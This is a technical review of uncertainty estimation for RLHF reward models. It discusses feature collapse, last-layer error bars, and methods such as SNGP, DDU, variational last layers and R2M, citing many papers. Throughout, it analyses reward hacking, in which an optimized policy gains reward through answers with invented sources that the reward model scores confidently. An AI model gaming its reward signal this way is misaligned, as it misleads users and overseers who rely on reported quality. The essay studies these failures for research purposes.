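Here g is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of a set of reference answers, for instance ones that people had preferred. The inner minimum has a closed form. The adversary moves w from ŵ by b in the direction −M⁻¹g, scaled to reach the edge of the ellipsoid, and the objective becomes

ŵᵀg − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

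The penalty is thus b times the error bar of the average change in features. This is never more than the average of the penalties on individual answers, because the length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths. With M = diag(201, 3) and b = 2, suppose that half of the policy's answers differ from the reference by (0, 1) and half by (0, −1). Penalizing each answer separately gives a penalty of 1.15 per answer. The worst-case objective gives no penalty, since any w that overrates one half underrates the other half by the same amount.

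Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this and present the milder penalty as an advantage, which it is if only w can be wrong. But errors in the features need not cancel. The reward model can overrate both halves for different reasons, and g would still be zero. The less conservative method therefore depends more on realizability than the per-answer penalty does.

The reference answers are meant to keep the policy from becoming too conservative. Zhang and colleagues show that these answers move the policy in a good direction if their true reward is positive on average. Comparisons alone can't confirm that the average is positive, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

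Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the whole distribution of possible rewards for an answer. Their adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, at a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The answer's effective reward is then −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. When β is very large the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero it is the worst reward the distribution allows, or for an ensemble the lowest score of any member. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is exactly

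μ − σ²/(2β).

A last-layer posterior is Gaussian, so this formula suits it. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, so there is no separate pessimism coefficient to tune.

They also derive a version with a plus sign, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward, from a Bayesian account of KL-regularised reinforcement learning that has no adversary. Pessimism is therefore an extra choice, and the selection argument above explains why someone might make it. A policy that maximises expected reward alone needs the penalty only to guard against a wrong posterior, because if the posterior were right, its mean would be an unbiased estimate of the true reward of whichever answer the policy picked.

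But the size of this uncertainty penalty depends on the same posterior. With β = 0.05, an error bar of 0.3 subtracts 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 points of reward, and an error bar of 0.6 subtracts 3.6. If the true uncertainty is 0.6 and the head estimates 0.3, the answer's reward is 2.7 points too high. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, so the extra 2.7 points multiply that answer's odds against a correctly scored one by e⁵⁴, or about 10²³.

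Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They suspect that the freely tuned coefficients in earlier methods were partly compensating for miscalibration, and they call calibration essential once theory fixes the coefficient. They also allow the adversary's penalty to be a multiple cβ, which would reintroduce a tuned constant. Such a constant can correct an error bar that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is accurate on the starting policy's answers and half its proper size on the answers the policy learns to write.

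## The view that frozen features cannot report what they have discarded

A frozen-feature error bar depends on an input only through its features, so two answers with the same features φ get the same prediction and error bar, even if one is excellent and the other is harmful. On this view, the error bar can be far too narrow on the answers a policy learns to write. Widening every interval by a constant does not fix this, because the backbone has removed the information needed to distinguish the two answers.

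### Why training discards information

Training shapes features to predict the training labels. If a property of the input never affects the labels, or always occurs together with a property the network already uses, the network can drop it without losing accuracy. This can cause feature collapse, where the backbone maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. The term goes back to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which gives a toy example of a classifier that can ignore one input variable and remain just as accurate. An input that is abnormal only in that variable then looks ordinary. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that discarding information may even improve accuracy on the training distribution if the network can rely on a spurious correlation instead.

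Suppose the first feature in the two-dimensional model from earlier now measures how well sourced an answer appears. All 100 training answers have real sources, features (1, 0) and rewards that average 1. Another answer has invented sources and a true reward of −1, but the backbone also maps it to (1, 0). Its predicted reward is 0.99 and its error bar is 0.10, so the truth is 20 error bars away. With 10,000 more well-sourced training answers, it would be about 200 error bars away. In the example about length, the error bar at least tripled as the error grew. Here the error bar is the same as for a well-sourced answer, and so is any other score computed from φ. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point about feature density, which must be identical for a familiar input and any input that collapses onto it.

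Some training objectives encourage feature collapse. In deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process sits on top of a network's features and both train together. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trace the collapse to the loss term log |K + σ²I|, where K records how similar the features of each pair of training inputs are. Once the model fits the data, training can lower the loss further only by shrinking this determinant, which shrinks as features become more similar. For two inputs with similarity k and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k², which falls from 1.21 for unrelated features to 0.21 for identical ones.

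Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and checked whether they were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One method classified 93.6% of the familiar images correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498. With a constraint that roughly preserves distances between inputs, its AUROC rose to 0.959 and its accuracy to 95.7%. A second method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958 with the constraint, so features did not always collapse completely without it.

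The constrained models also had residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and this difference in architecture may explain much of the gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to these connections. In the same experiments, some features that did not help classification collapsed completely even when the network also had to reconstruct its input.

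A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has no determinant term, so it lacks this active pressure. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all members of a class nearly the same features. That mechanism is less relevant to reward models, which have no classes. Reward models can still discard information, because their training gives no incentive to keep what the comparisons don't require.

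Research on adversarial examples describes a related problem, excessive invariance, in which an input changes enough that a person would label it differently but the network's output stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) changed the content of almost any image in two standard datasets this way. They blame the usual classification loss, which does not require a network to use everything in the image that bears on the label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a network to withstand small perturbations can make the problem worse.

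This supports the view only in part, because the activations that stayed fixed in the 2018 experiments were the class scores, which are computed from the features. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network for their main analysis, so the rest of the final layer still contained the information missing from the scores, and a second classifier could use it. If a head does not use information that the features still contain, φ differs between the two inputs and the error bar can differ too. Frozen-feature error bars have to be the same for both inputs only when the backbone has already discarded the information that distinguishes them.

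### What a policy does with collapsed features

Collapse alone does not reward a policy for writing worse answers. If the policy replaces a well-sourced answer with a fabricated one that has the same features, neither the predicted reward nor any penalty based on the error bar changes. Two answers with the same features also keep the same odds relative to each other, because the optimal policy weights both by the same factor, exp(r/β). If 1% of the answers with features (1, 0) were fabricated before training, 1% of them are fabricated afterwards.

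The danger is that poor answers can be easier to produce than good answers with the same well-covered features. Suppose that on a hard prompt the starting policy gives a modest, honest answer 94.9% of the time, invents sources 5% of the time and finds real ones 0.1% of the time. The modest answers have features (0.5, 0) and a true reward of 0.5, which the model predicts almost exactly. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy invents sources 87% of the time and finds real ones 2% of the time. The average predicted reward rises from 0.52 to 0.93, while the average true reward falls from 0.43 to −0.79. Fabricated answers outnumber well-sourced ones by 50 to 1 both before and after training, but the two kinds now replace most of the modest answers. A 95% interval contains the true reward for only one in 51 of the answers with features (1, 0).

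Subtracting one error bar from each prediction lowers the share of fabricated answers only from 87% to 81%, because the error bar is 0.05 for modest answers and 0.10 for the others.

In other situations the penalty itself moves the policy towards fabrication. Compare four possible answers to another prompt:

| Answer | Features | Predicted reward | Error bar | Prediction minus one error bar | True reward |
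|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, in an unfamiliar way | (1.2, 1) | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.18 | −1 |
| Good, in an unfamiliar way | (1.1, 1) | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Real sources | (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Invented sources | (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | −1 |

Without a penalty, the answer that is poor in an unfamiliar way scores highest. The penalty lowers that answer's score sharply, as intended, but it also lowers the score of the best of the four answers. The answers with real and invented sources now tie for the top score, and the policy will mostly write whichever of the two it was already more likely to write. If that is the answer with invented sources, the penalty has replaced a failure that had a large error bar with an equally bad one that has a small error bar.

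This argument is a deduction from the formulas, and the numbers are invented to illustrate it, but its premise comes from how designers of uncertainty penalties describe their aim. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents its penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is confident, and so away from strategies that might exploit it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an ensemble to favour actions with high value and low uncertainty. Both aims make sense only if confidence implies accuracy, which is why Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential. Under feature collapse, confidence no longer implies accuracy, even though the variance formula is still correct.

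The amount of harm depends on whether good or bad answers reach the well-covered features more easily. If the starting policy in the first example found real sources 5% of the time and invented them 0.1% of the time, the same training would produce 87% well-sourced answers. The true reward would rise even though the error bar would be just as uninformative as before. An improvement in the policy therefore can't rule out collapse.

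Measurements during training could do more to detect it. A policy that exploits collapse can't push the predicted reward above the level of the familiar answers it imitates, which is 0.99 in the example. Its gold reward would fall while its predicted rewards and error bars stayed in their normal range. A policy that exploits extrapolation, as in the example about length, would raise both its predicted rewards and its error bars.

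### Atypical features and new inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, provide the most systematic evidence that features can fail to separate new inputs from familiar ones. They point out that distances in feature space measure only whether an input's representation is atypical, which is a different question from whether the input comes from a new distribution. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from either, and it may then confidently classify a dog as a truck.

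In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. They scored unfamiliarity with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far φ lies from a class's average features and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. This distance closely resembles √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) but is centred on a class average instead of zero. It separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

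To find out how much better any feature-based method could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and new inputs, which a real detector would not have. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score irreducible error, reasoning that no feature-based method can separate inputs whose features are indistinguishable. They tested the oracle on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images from other classes as the new inputs. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error was above 5%.

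"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this measurement. A linear oracle can miss differences that a curved boundary would detect, and both the Mahalanobis distance and the frozen-feature error bar are curved functions of φ. The 5% estimate of how much the features overlap may therefore be too high. When the features collapse exactly, however, the claim is true by definition.

Irrelevant directions in feature space can also weaken detection when the features do contain the relevant difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best revealed a particular set of new images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one set of new images made detection of other sets worse, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. A frozen-feature error bar has the same problem because it widens in every direction that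 the training data cover poorly, whether or not that direction is related to reward.

They also tested last-layer Laplace itself by fitting a three-class head, for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, to features from a network trained on ImageNet and varying the amount of data. As the data increased, the posterior over the head's weights contracted and the detection of new inputs got worse, approaching that of a head with no uncertainty. The neural-linear error bar shrinks in the same way, although additional familiar data provide no information about what the backbone has discarded.

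These experiments all test whether features can detect unfamiliar inputs, which is more than an error bar needs to do. A new input needs a wide error bar only if its prediction is wrong. The classifier had to be wrong about dogs because none of its three labels was correct, but a reward model can score an unfamiliar answer accurately. Li and colleagues show that features often do not distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, but not how often this failure coincides with a large reward error.

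### Whether large language models discard less

Defenders of frozen features can reply that a three-class classifier is a poor proxy for a reward model. A language model learns to predict almost any kind of text, so it has to retain far more of its input than the classifier does. Language models are also built on transformers, which have the residual connections that seem to protect image networks from collapse.

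The best support for this reply comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different features at the last token, where a reward model usually attaches its head. The squared distance between the two feature vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights almost surely miss. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive, then shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the measure-zero set.

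They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same features. Given the hidden states at every position, their algorithm recovered the exact text by trying possible tokens one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on the theorem and identifies computing the text efficiently as the remaining difficulty. The theorem covers language-model training and excludes rounding to low precision. But the Bradley-Terry loss is also analytic, so exact collapse is probably not a realistic worry for reward models.

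Features that differ may still be very close together, and Nikolaou and colleagues counted any distance above one millionth as a difference. Suppose the backbone maps answers with invented sources to (1, 0.001) and answers with real sources to (1, 0). The features are now distinct, but both error bars are 0.0995 to four decimal places. Realizability holds again, because the weights w\* = (1, −2000) give the correct rewards of 1 for real sources and −1 for invented ones. But the ellipsoid guarantee requires a bound S on the length of w\*, and S must now be at least 2,000, which makes the guaranteed interval for either answer about ±200 points of reward. So injectivity can restore the guarantee without making it useful. For the error bars to separate the two answers, their features must differ by a reasonably large amount, and the theorem does not ensure that.

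Pretraining seems to increase such differences. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet images and counted how many images from new classes also passed. With four scores based on the classifier's outputs, 83% to 86% of the new-class images passed for a small network and 45% to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2. The improvement is large, but about half of the new-class images still went undetected.

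Their one test on language models was less encouraging. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on its own test data. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95% of examples from a set based on image captions and 83% to 88% of examples from a set based on Wikipedia questions. The image-caption set uses the same task as the training data, so BART's high confidence there may have been justified. BART is small and old by current standards, and the scores came from its output probabilities, so the test is weak evidence about distances in the features of a modern reward model.

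Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared standard reward models with a version called InfoRM, using four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. InfoRM compresses each answer into a vector trained to predict preferences while keeping as little other information about the answer as possible. GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, irrelevant content and padding to identify which of the trained policies' answers exploited the reward model. In the space of InfoRM's vectors, these answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances from the starting policy's answers than normal answers did, for all four models on 15 datasets. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

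The result for standard reward models is weaker evidence that their features are inadequate than it first appears. Miao and colleagues present it as a two-dimensional plot without error rates, and they highlight outliers that were not exploits. Features that retain too much irrelevant detail would be expected to produce such false alarms, whereas collapse would hide exploits among normal answers. The bottleneck discards more information than a standard reward model yet makes exploitation easier to see, so detection depends on which information is discarded.

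In the bottleneck, only the Mahalanobis distance separated exploits clearly, while Euclidean distance left a heavy overlap. On the features of an ordinary image network, however, Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they moved from Mahalanobis weighting to equal weights in all directions. The frozen-feature error bar weights directions much as the Mahalanobis distance does, so it may work well only on features that contain little besides what people care about.

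Miao and colleagues also came close to testing the argument about penalized optimization. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the bottleneck distance from the reward, which should push a policy towards familiar features. GPT-4 then marked fewer answers as exploits. If poor answers could easily produce familiar features, exploitation would have continued without raising the penalty. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the penalized policy also won more often than it lost against a policy trained on the same reward model without the penalty. With Llama 2, it won 39% of comparisons and lost 16% on prompts about avoiding harm, and won 28% and lost 24% on prompts about being helpful.

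This counts against the pessimistic prediction, at least for the kinds of exploitation that GPT-4 can recognise. GPT-4 checked for caution, irrelevance and padding, which can all be seen in the text of an answer. An answer with invented but plausible sources fits none of those descriptions, and a judge that doesn't check the sources could prefer it for the same reason the reward model does.

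## The view that features must be reshaped or updated

If the backbone gives answers with invented sources nearly the same features as answers with real ones, one remedy is to keep the last-layer error bar and change the backbone. Suppose a new backbone moved answers with invented sources from (1, 0.001) to (1, 0.5), while the 100 well-sourced training answers stayed at (1, 0). The error bar for an answer with invented sources would rise from 0.10 to 0.51. Subtracting two error bars from the prediction of 0.99 would leave −0.03 for answers with invented sources and 0.79 for those with real ones, so the pessimistic score would correctly rank the well-sourced answers higher.

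The guarantee would also become useful again. The weights (1, −4) give both kinds of answer their correct reward, and their length is about 4.1, compared with 2,000 for the old features. The guaranteed interval shrinks from ±200 to ±0.7 for a well-sourced answer and ±3.8 for one with an invented source. The second interval is wide, which is appropriate for an answer unlike anything in the training data, and it contains the true reward of −1.

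On this view, the formula for the error bar is sound, and the problem is how networks normally learn φ. Researchers have tried to fix this by constraining the backbone, training it together with the head's uncertainty, or letting the features change along with the policy.

### Features that preserve distances

A backbone preserves distances if, for every pair of inputs,

K₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂ · d(x₁, x₂),

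where d is a distance between inputs and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since inputs that differ must have features that differ. The upper bound stops the features from jumping when the input barely changes, which would make the network generalise poorly.

The usual way to enforce this is spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value, the most the layer can stretch any vector. It relies on residual connections. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times as much as its input, where c is below 1, the block's output changes by between 1 − c and 1 + c times as much as the input. With c = 0.5, ten consecutive blocks give K₁ = 0.001 and K₂ = 58. Both constants are positive, as required, but inputs 1 apart could still have features only 0.001 apart, which was too close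 to be useful in the example about sources.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) puts a Gaussian process on top of such features. Postels and colleagues describe how this works in practice: SNGP passes the features through random cosine functions and applies a Laplace approximation to the weights on their outputs. Its error bar therefore has the same form as the neural-linear one, with the cosine outputs in place of φ.

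DUQ, the method from the 2020 paper that named feature collapse, instead uses a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the gradient with respect to the input is much shorter or much longer than a target length. DUQ measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre. Computing the penalty requires gradients of gradients, which is slow. DUQ also rates an ambiguous image as unfamiliar, even if the training data contained many like it, because its features lie between two centres and far from both.

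*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* proposed a simpler method, DDU, to avoid this confusion. It trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization and residual connections, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density under these Gaussians marks an input as unfamiliar, while the classifier's probabilities indicate ambiguity. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979 over 25 runs, against 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. SNGP scored 0.940 and DUQ 0.937, no better than an ordinary network's 0.944. On the harder task of detecting images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, DDU scored 0.913, the ensemble 0.921 and the ordinary network 0.894.

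These results made it plausible in 2021 that one constrained network could replace an ensemble. A larger comparison has since weakened that case. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran 23 methods on ImageNet under one protocol. They also measured each network's accuracy after rejecting its most uncertain images, averaged over all rejection rates.

| Method | AUROC, similar new images | AUROC, very different images | Average accuracy with rejection |
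|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |

DDU beat the ordinary network only on very different images, and SNGP did not beat it at all. The Laplace approximation, which does not constrain distances, matched the ensemble at detecting new images. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the distance constraint in DDU and SNGP may have come too late to reshape the features much.

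The last column of the table is more relevant to a reward model because it depends on whether the uncertain predictions are wrong, although it also depends on how accurate the classifier is. The Laplace approximation did worse than the ordinary network in this column, despite being better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Postels and colleagues explain that this can happen because a method can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly without taking the predictive model into account.

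Postels and colleagues therefore tested whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls when images get gradually worse. Their tests included synthetically corrupted photographs and street scenes from a driving simulator, in which the network has to label every pixel. Methods of this family, including SNGP, DUQ and DDU, detected new kinds of images well but were poorly calibrated under gradual shift. By "calibrated" the paper means that uncertainty correlates with performance, so the methods failed at ranking predictions by reliability. Whether their intervals have the right coverage is a separate question. The result matters for policies because a policy in training also moves gradually away from its starting point, and the error bar has to widen as accuracy falls at each step.

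Distance preservation also has a mathematical limit. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which the type of network in DDU's main experiments reduces to 640 features. By the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere into a space with fewer dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. At least two very different possible images therefore have identical features, so K₁ is zero. The argument about residual blocks doesn't contradict this, because it covers only blocks that keep the number of dimensions the same.

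Defenders can reply that real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and that the lower bound needs to hold only there. This is reasonable for ordinary shift, but an optimizer that can choose any input may leave that part of the space. The shortage of dimensions matters less for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token answers, and a ball of radius 69 in 512 dimensions can hold them all at least 1 apart.

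For text, the harder problem is choosing which distance to preserve. Postels and colleagues point out that the constraint depends on a fixed distance, that a suitable one is difficult to choose for complex data, and that a poor choice can discard useful information or make the features overly sensitive. Changing one digit in a citation can turn a real source into an invented one, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning. The lower bound makes the paraphrase look unfamiliar, and the upper bound keeps the features of the two citations close together. If the citations are 0.01 apart as inputs and K₂ is 10, their features can be at most 0.1 apart, and a linear head needs weights of length 20 or more to give them rewards that differ by 2. The constraint therefore undermines the error bar wherever a small edit changes the reward a lot.

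None of these experiments measured coverage on inputs that a policy had optimized. The closest was an active learning test by Hofman and colleagues, which used the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. They then measured the model's accuracy rather than its coverage, and the test selected uncertain examples, whereas a policy optimizes for high predictions.

### Training the features and the head's uncertainty together

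A distance constraint treats every difference between inputs alike, whether or not it affects the label. The alternative is to let the labels shape the features, as in normal training, but to include the head's uncertainty in the loss. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, do this with a Gaussian over the head weights, with mean w̄ and covariance S. For regression with noise variance σ² and T training examples, they maximise

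average of [ log N(y; w̄ᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ / (2σ²) ] − KL(Gaussian ‖ prior) / T,

plus the usual penalties on the size of the other parameters. The logarithm rewards a good fit. The next term is a penalty on the squared error bar at the training inputs, and the KL term stops the Gaussian from shrinking to a point. All the gradients that involve φ flow back into the backbone, so the features adapt to the error bar as well as to the labels.

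With fixed features and unit noise variance, the best S is exactly Λ⁻¹, the neural-linear covariance. Joint training therefore changes the features but not the formula for the error bar. It may even bring back feature collapse. At the best w̄ and S, the main part of the objective equals the exact likelihood of the training labels, averaged over the prior on the head. That likelihood contains the determinant that, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues, encourages features to collapse. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that flexible features can make the posterior far too narrow, but report that the randomness of training on small batches prevents this in practice.

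Their experiments compare joint training with fitting the same kind of head to frozen features. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.022 with joint training, 0.024 with frozen features and 0.010 with last-layer Laplace, which also uses frozen features. On CIFAR-100, joint training had the smallest gap at 0.040, compared with 0.063 for frozen features and 0.210 for Laplace. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, joint training also detected house numbers better than frozen features, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.943. But the detection score was the probability of the most likely class, so this comparison provides little evidence about the error bar itself.

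The variational last layer does less well in other comparisons. On each of six small regression datasets, an ensemble assigned a higher probability to the held-out labels than the variational last layer did. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, the variational last layer had AUROCs of 0.683 and 0.708, well below those of the ordinary network. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) objects that the method captures uncertainty only in the linear readout, and so forecasts uncertainty poorly where data are sparse. Some methods also model uncertainty inside the backbone. Laplace-LoRA, for example, models it in small trainable additions to the backbone's layers.

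Harrison and colleagues ran one test in which a policy chose the inputs. In the wheel bandit, designed by Riquelme and colleagues, the learner sees a random point in a disc and picks one of five actions. One action always gives a moderate reward, and each of the others gives a high reward only in its own region near the edge. When these regions are small, a learner that stops exploring too early never finds them. With the smallest regions, the variational last layer lost 24% as much reward as a random agent, compared with 53% for the neural-linear method. This is strong evidence of policy improvement. However, the learner got a true reward after every action, including those it had overrated. The paper also reports only lost reward, not how often the intervals contained the true value.

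### A reward model with uncertain features

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to RLHF and makes the features uncertain as well as the head. The reward is r = θᵀΦ, where θ holds the strengths of 1,024 factors in one answer and Φ holds the factors' weights, which are the same for all answers. No entry of θ or Φ can be negative, and the priors favour small entries. For each entry of θ, a small network uses the backbone's features to produce a separate Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. Training samples θ and Φ, computes the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds a KL penalty for departing from the priors.

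Each factor is meant to capture one recognisable trait, such as refusing a request or giving step-by-step instructions, so that a near-zero weight in Φ can switch off a misleading one. This seems to work for length. On comparisons where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for the new one.

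The spread of θ is not a reliable error bar, though. The distribution of θ depends on the answer only through the backbone's features, so feature collapse affects it too. The weak KL penalty is a second reason for doubt. An exact variational treatment would give the penalty for each answer's θ a weight of 1. Duan and colleagues use 0.00001 because that produced the most accurate reward model. This is a sensible way to choose a regulariser, but it means the prior has almost no effect on how wide the distributions are.

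In one of two tests of the reward model under optimization, they used best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, and a separate gold model scored the answers. With a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters, the standard reward model showed overoptimization as n grew, while the new one stayed in line with the gold reward. Training these reward models included small adjustments to the backbone, so the result supports joint training.

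The other test used reinforcement learning on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, followed by eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The paper's summary gives average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models, but its individual benchmark scores show average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. For the first model, two reading and trivia benchmarks account for 94% of the total gain, and a policy trained with InfoRM averaged about the same as the starting model. For the second, one of the competing reward models did better, averaging 63.9 against 62.3.

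In head-to-head comparisons on difficult prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained model 50% of the time and its starting point 22% of the time. Two human experts, who judged 50 pairs, preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the starting point 31% of the time. These results show that training helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian design, because the starting point had not been trained in the same way against another reward model.

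Duan and colleagues describe the reward model in their reinforcement learning runs as fully fine-tuned, but they state in their appendix that only the value head was updated. If the appendix is correct, the backbone was frozen, and these runs are evidence about a better head on existing features. They also suggest that the Bayesian treatment calibrates the model's uncertainty, but the accuracy, gold reward and win rates they report don't measure coverage, either on ordinary answers or on the optimized policy's answers.

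### Features that follow the policy

Both approaches so far fix the features before the policy starts to optimize. A backbone suited to the starting policy's answers may not suit later ones, so the remaining option is to keep updating the reward model during reinforcement learning.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce one such method, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing an answer. An attention layer picks out relevant parts of these vectors and combines them with the reward model's own features, and the head scores the combination. Early in training, the reward model's own features get nearly all the weight, and the policy's hidden states gain influence later. R2M keeps the reward model's backbone frozen throughout but retrains the attention layer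 and the head after every policy update.

A good argument for this design is that the average reward at a given φ changes with the policy, so a head that takes only φ as input cannot be right for both the early and the late policy. The hidden states contain information about the policy that φ lacks, and the head could use it to distinguish the two.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on a standard set of chat prompts to 38.2%, from 30.2% for the same reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. On a summarization task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. These gains required retraining the attention layer and head. When both stayed untrained, the win rate was 27.4% on the chat prompts and 50.6% on summarization. Retraining the head without the hidden states gave 31.8% on the chat prompts but only 66.9% on summarization, worse than with the fixed reward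 model.

R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains the model to prefer the first to the second. An additional loss term widens the gaps between scores. If the highest-scoring answer contains invented sources, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for it. Huang and colleagues recognise the weakness of such labels when they explain why retraining the head alone gains so little. Yet the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment, so training on its own labels did not only reinforce its mistakes. Those comparisons came from an existing dataset, and accuracy on the trained policy's answers could differ.

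Their theorem is also more modest than it looks. It bounds the average reward error by

√(1 − γ) · C + ΔD · L,

where γ measures how closely the combined features match ideal ones, ΔD measures how far the policy's distribution has moved, and C and L are constants. The bound for a fixed reward model has C in place of √(1 − γ) · C. R2M improves the part of the bound that concerns features, while the part that grows with the policy's shift is the same for both. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

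A more direct approach is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the whole reward model on them between rounds of reinforcement learning. This can train the backbone to separate real sources from invented ones, provided that labelers check the sources. Huang and colleagues consider full retraining at every step too expensive. Even with an unlimited budget, each new reward model is trained on the previous policy's answers, and the next policy optimizes against any remaining errors.

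### Why old error bars lose their meaning

Changing the features can make the error bar wrong, because Λ is a sum over the old feature vectors. In the model with 100 training answers at (1, 0) and Λ = diag(101, 1), retraining could swap the two features and the two head weights. Every prediction would stay the same, but the familiar answers would now be at (0, 1). With the old Λ, their error bar would rise from 0.10 to 1, while answers in the unfamiliar direction would get an error bar of 0.10. A real update mixes hundreds of features in less obvious ways, and nobody could detect the mistake from the predictions alone.

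Recomputing Λ fixes this example, but it requires a pass over all the stored training answers after every update, and the new error bars may still not be comparable with the old ones. Suppose an update doubles all the features and halves the head weights, which again changes no prediction. The recomputed error bar for familiar answers is still 0.10, but for answers in the unfamiliar direction it rises from 1 to 2, even though the update added no information about those answers. It rises because the prior variance stays at 1/λ, so doubling the features doubles the size of the rewards the prior allows. A pessimism coefficient that worked well in one round can therefore be too strict or too lenient in the next.

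Retraining also breaks the proof of the ellipsoid guarantee, which requires noise with mean zero given the features. A retrained backbone recomputes the features after being trained on the labels, so the features may depend on the noise. The same is true of any backbone trained on the labels later used to fit the head, including the jointly trained models above. Features also drift in bandit algorithms that retrain their networks, although these algorithms keep receiving true rewards for the actions they choose.

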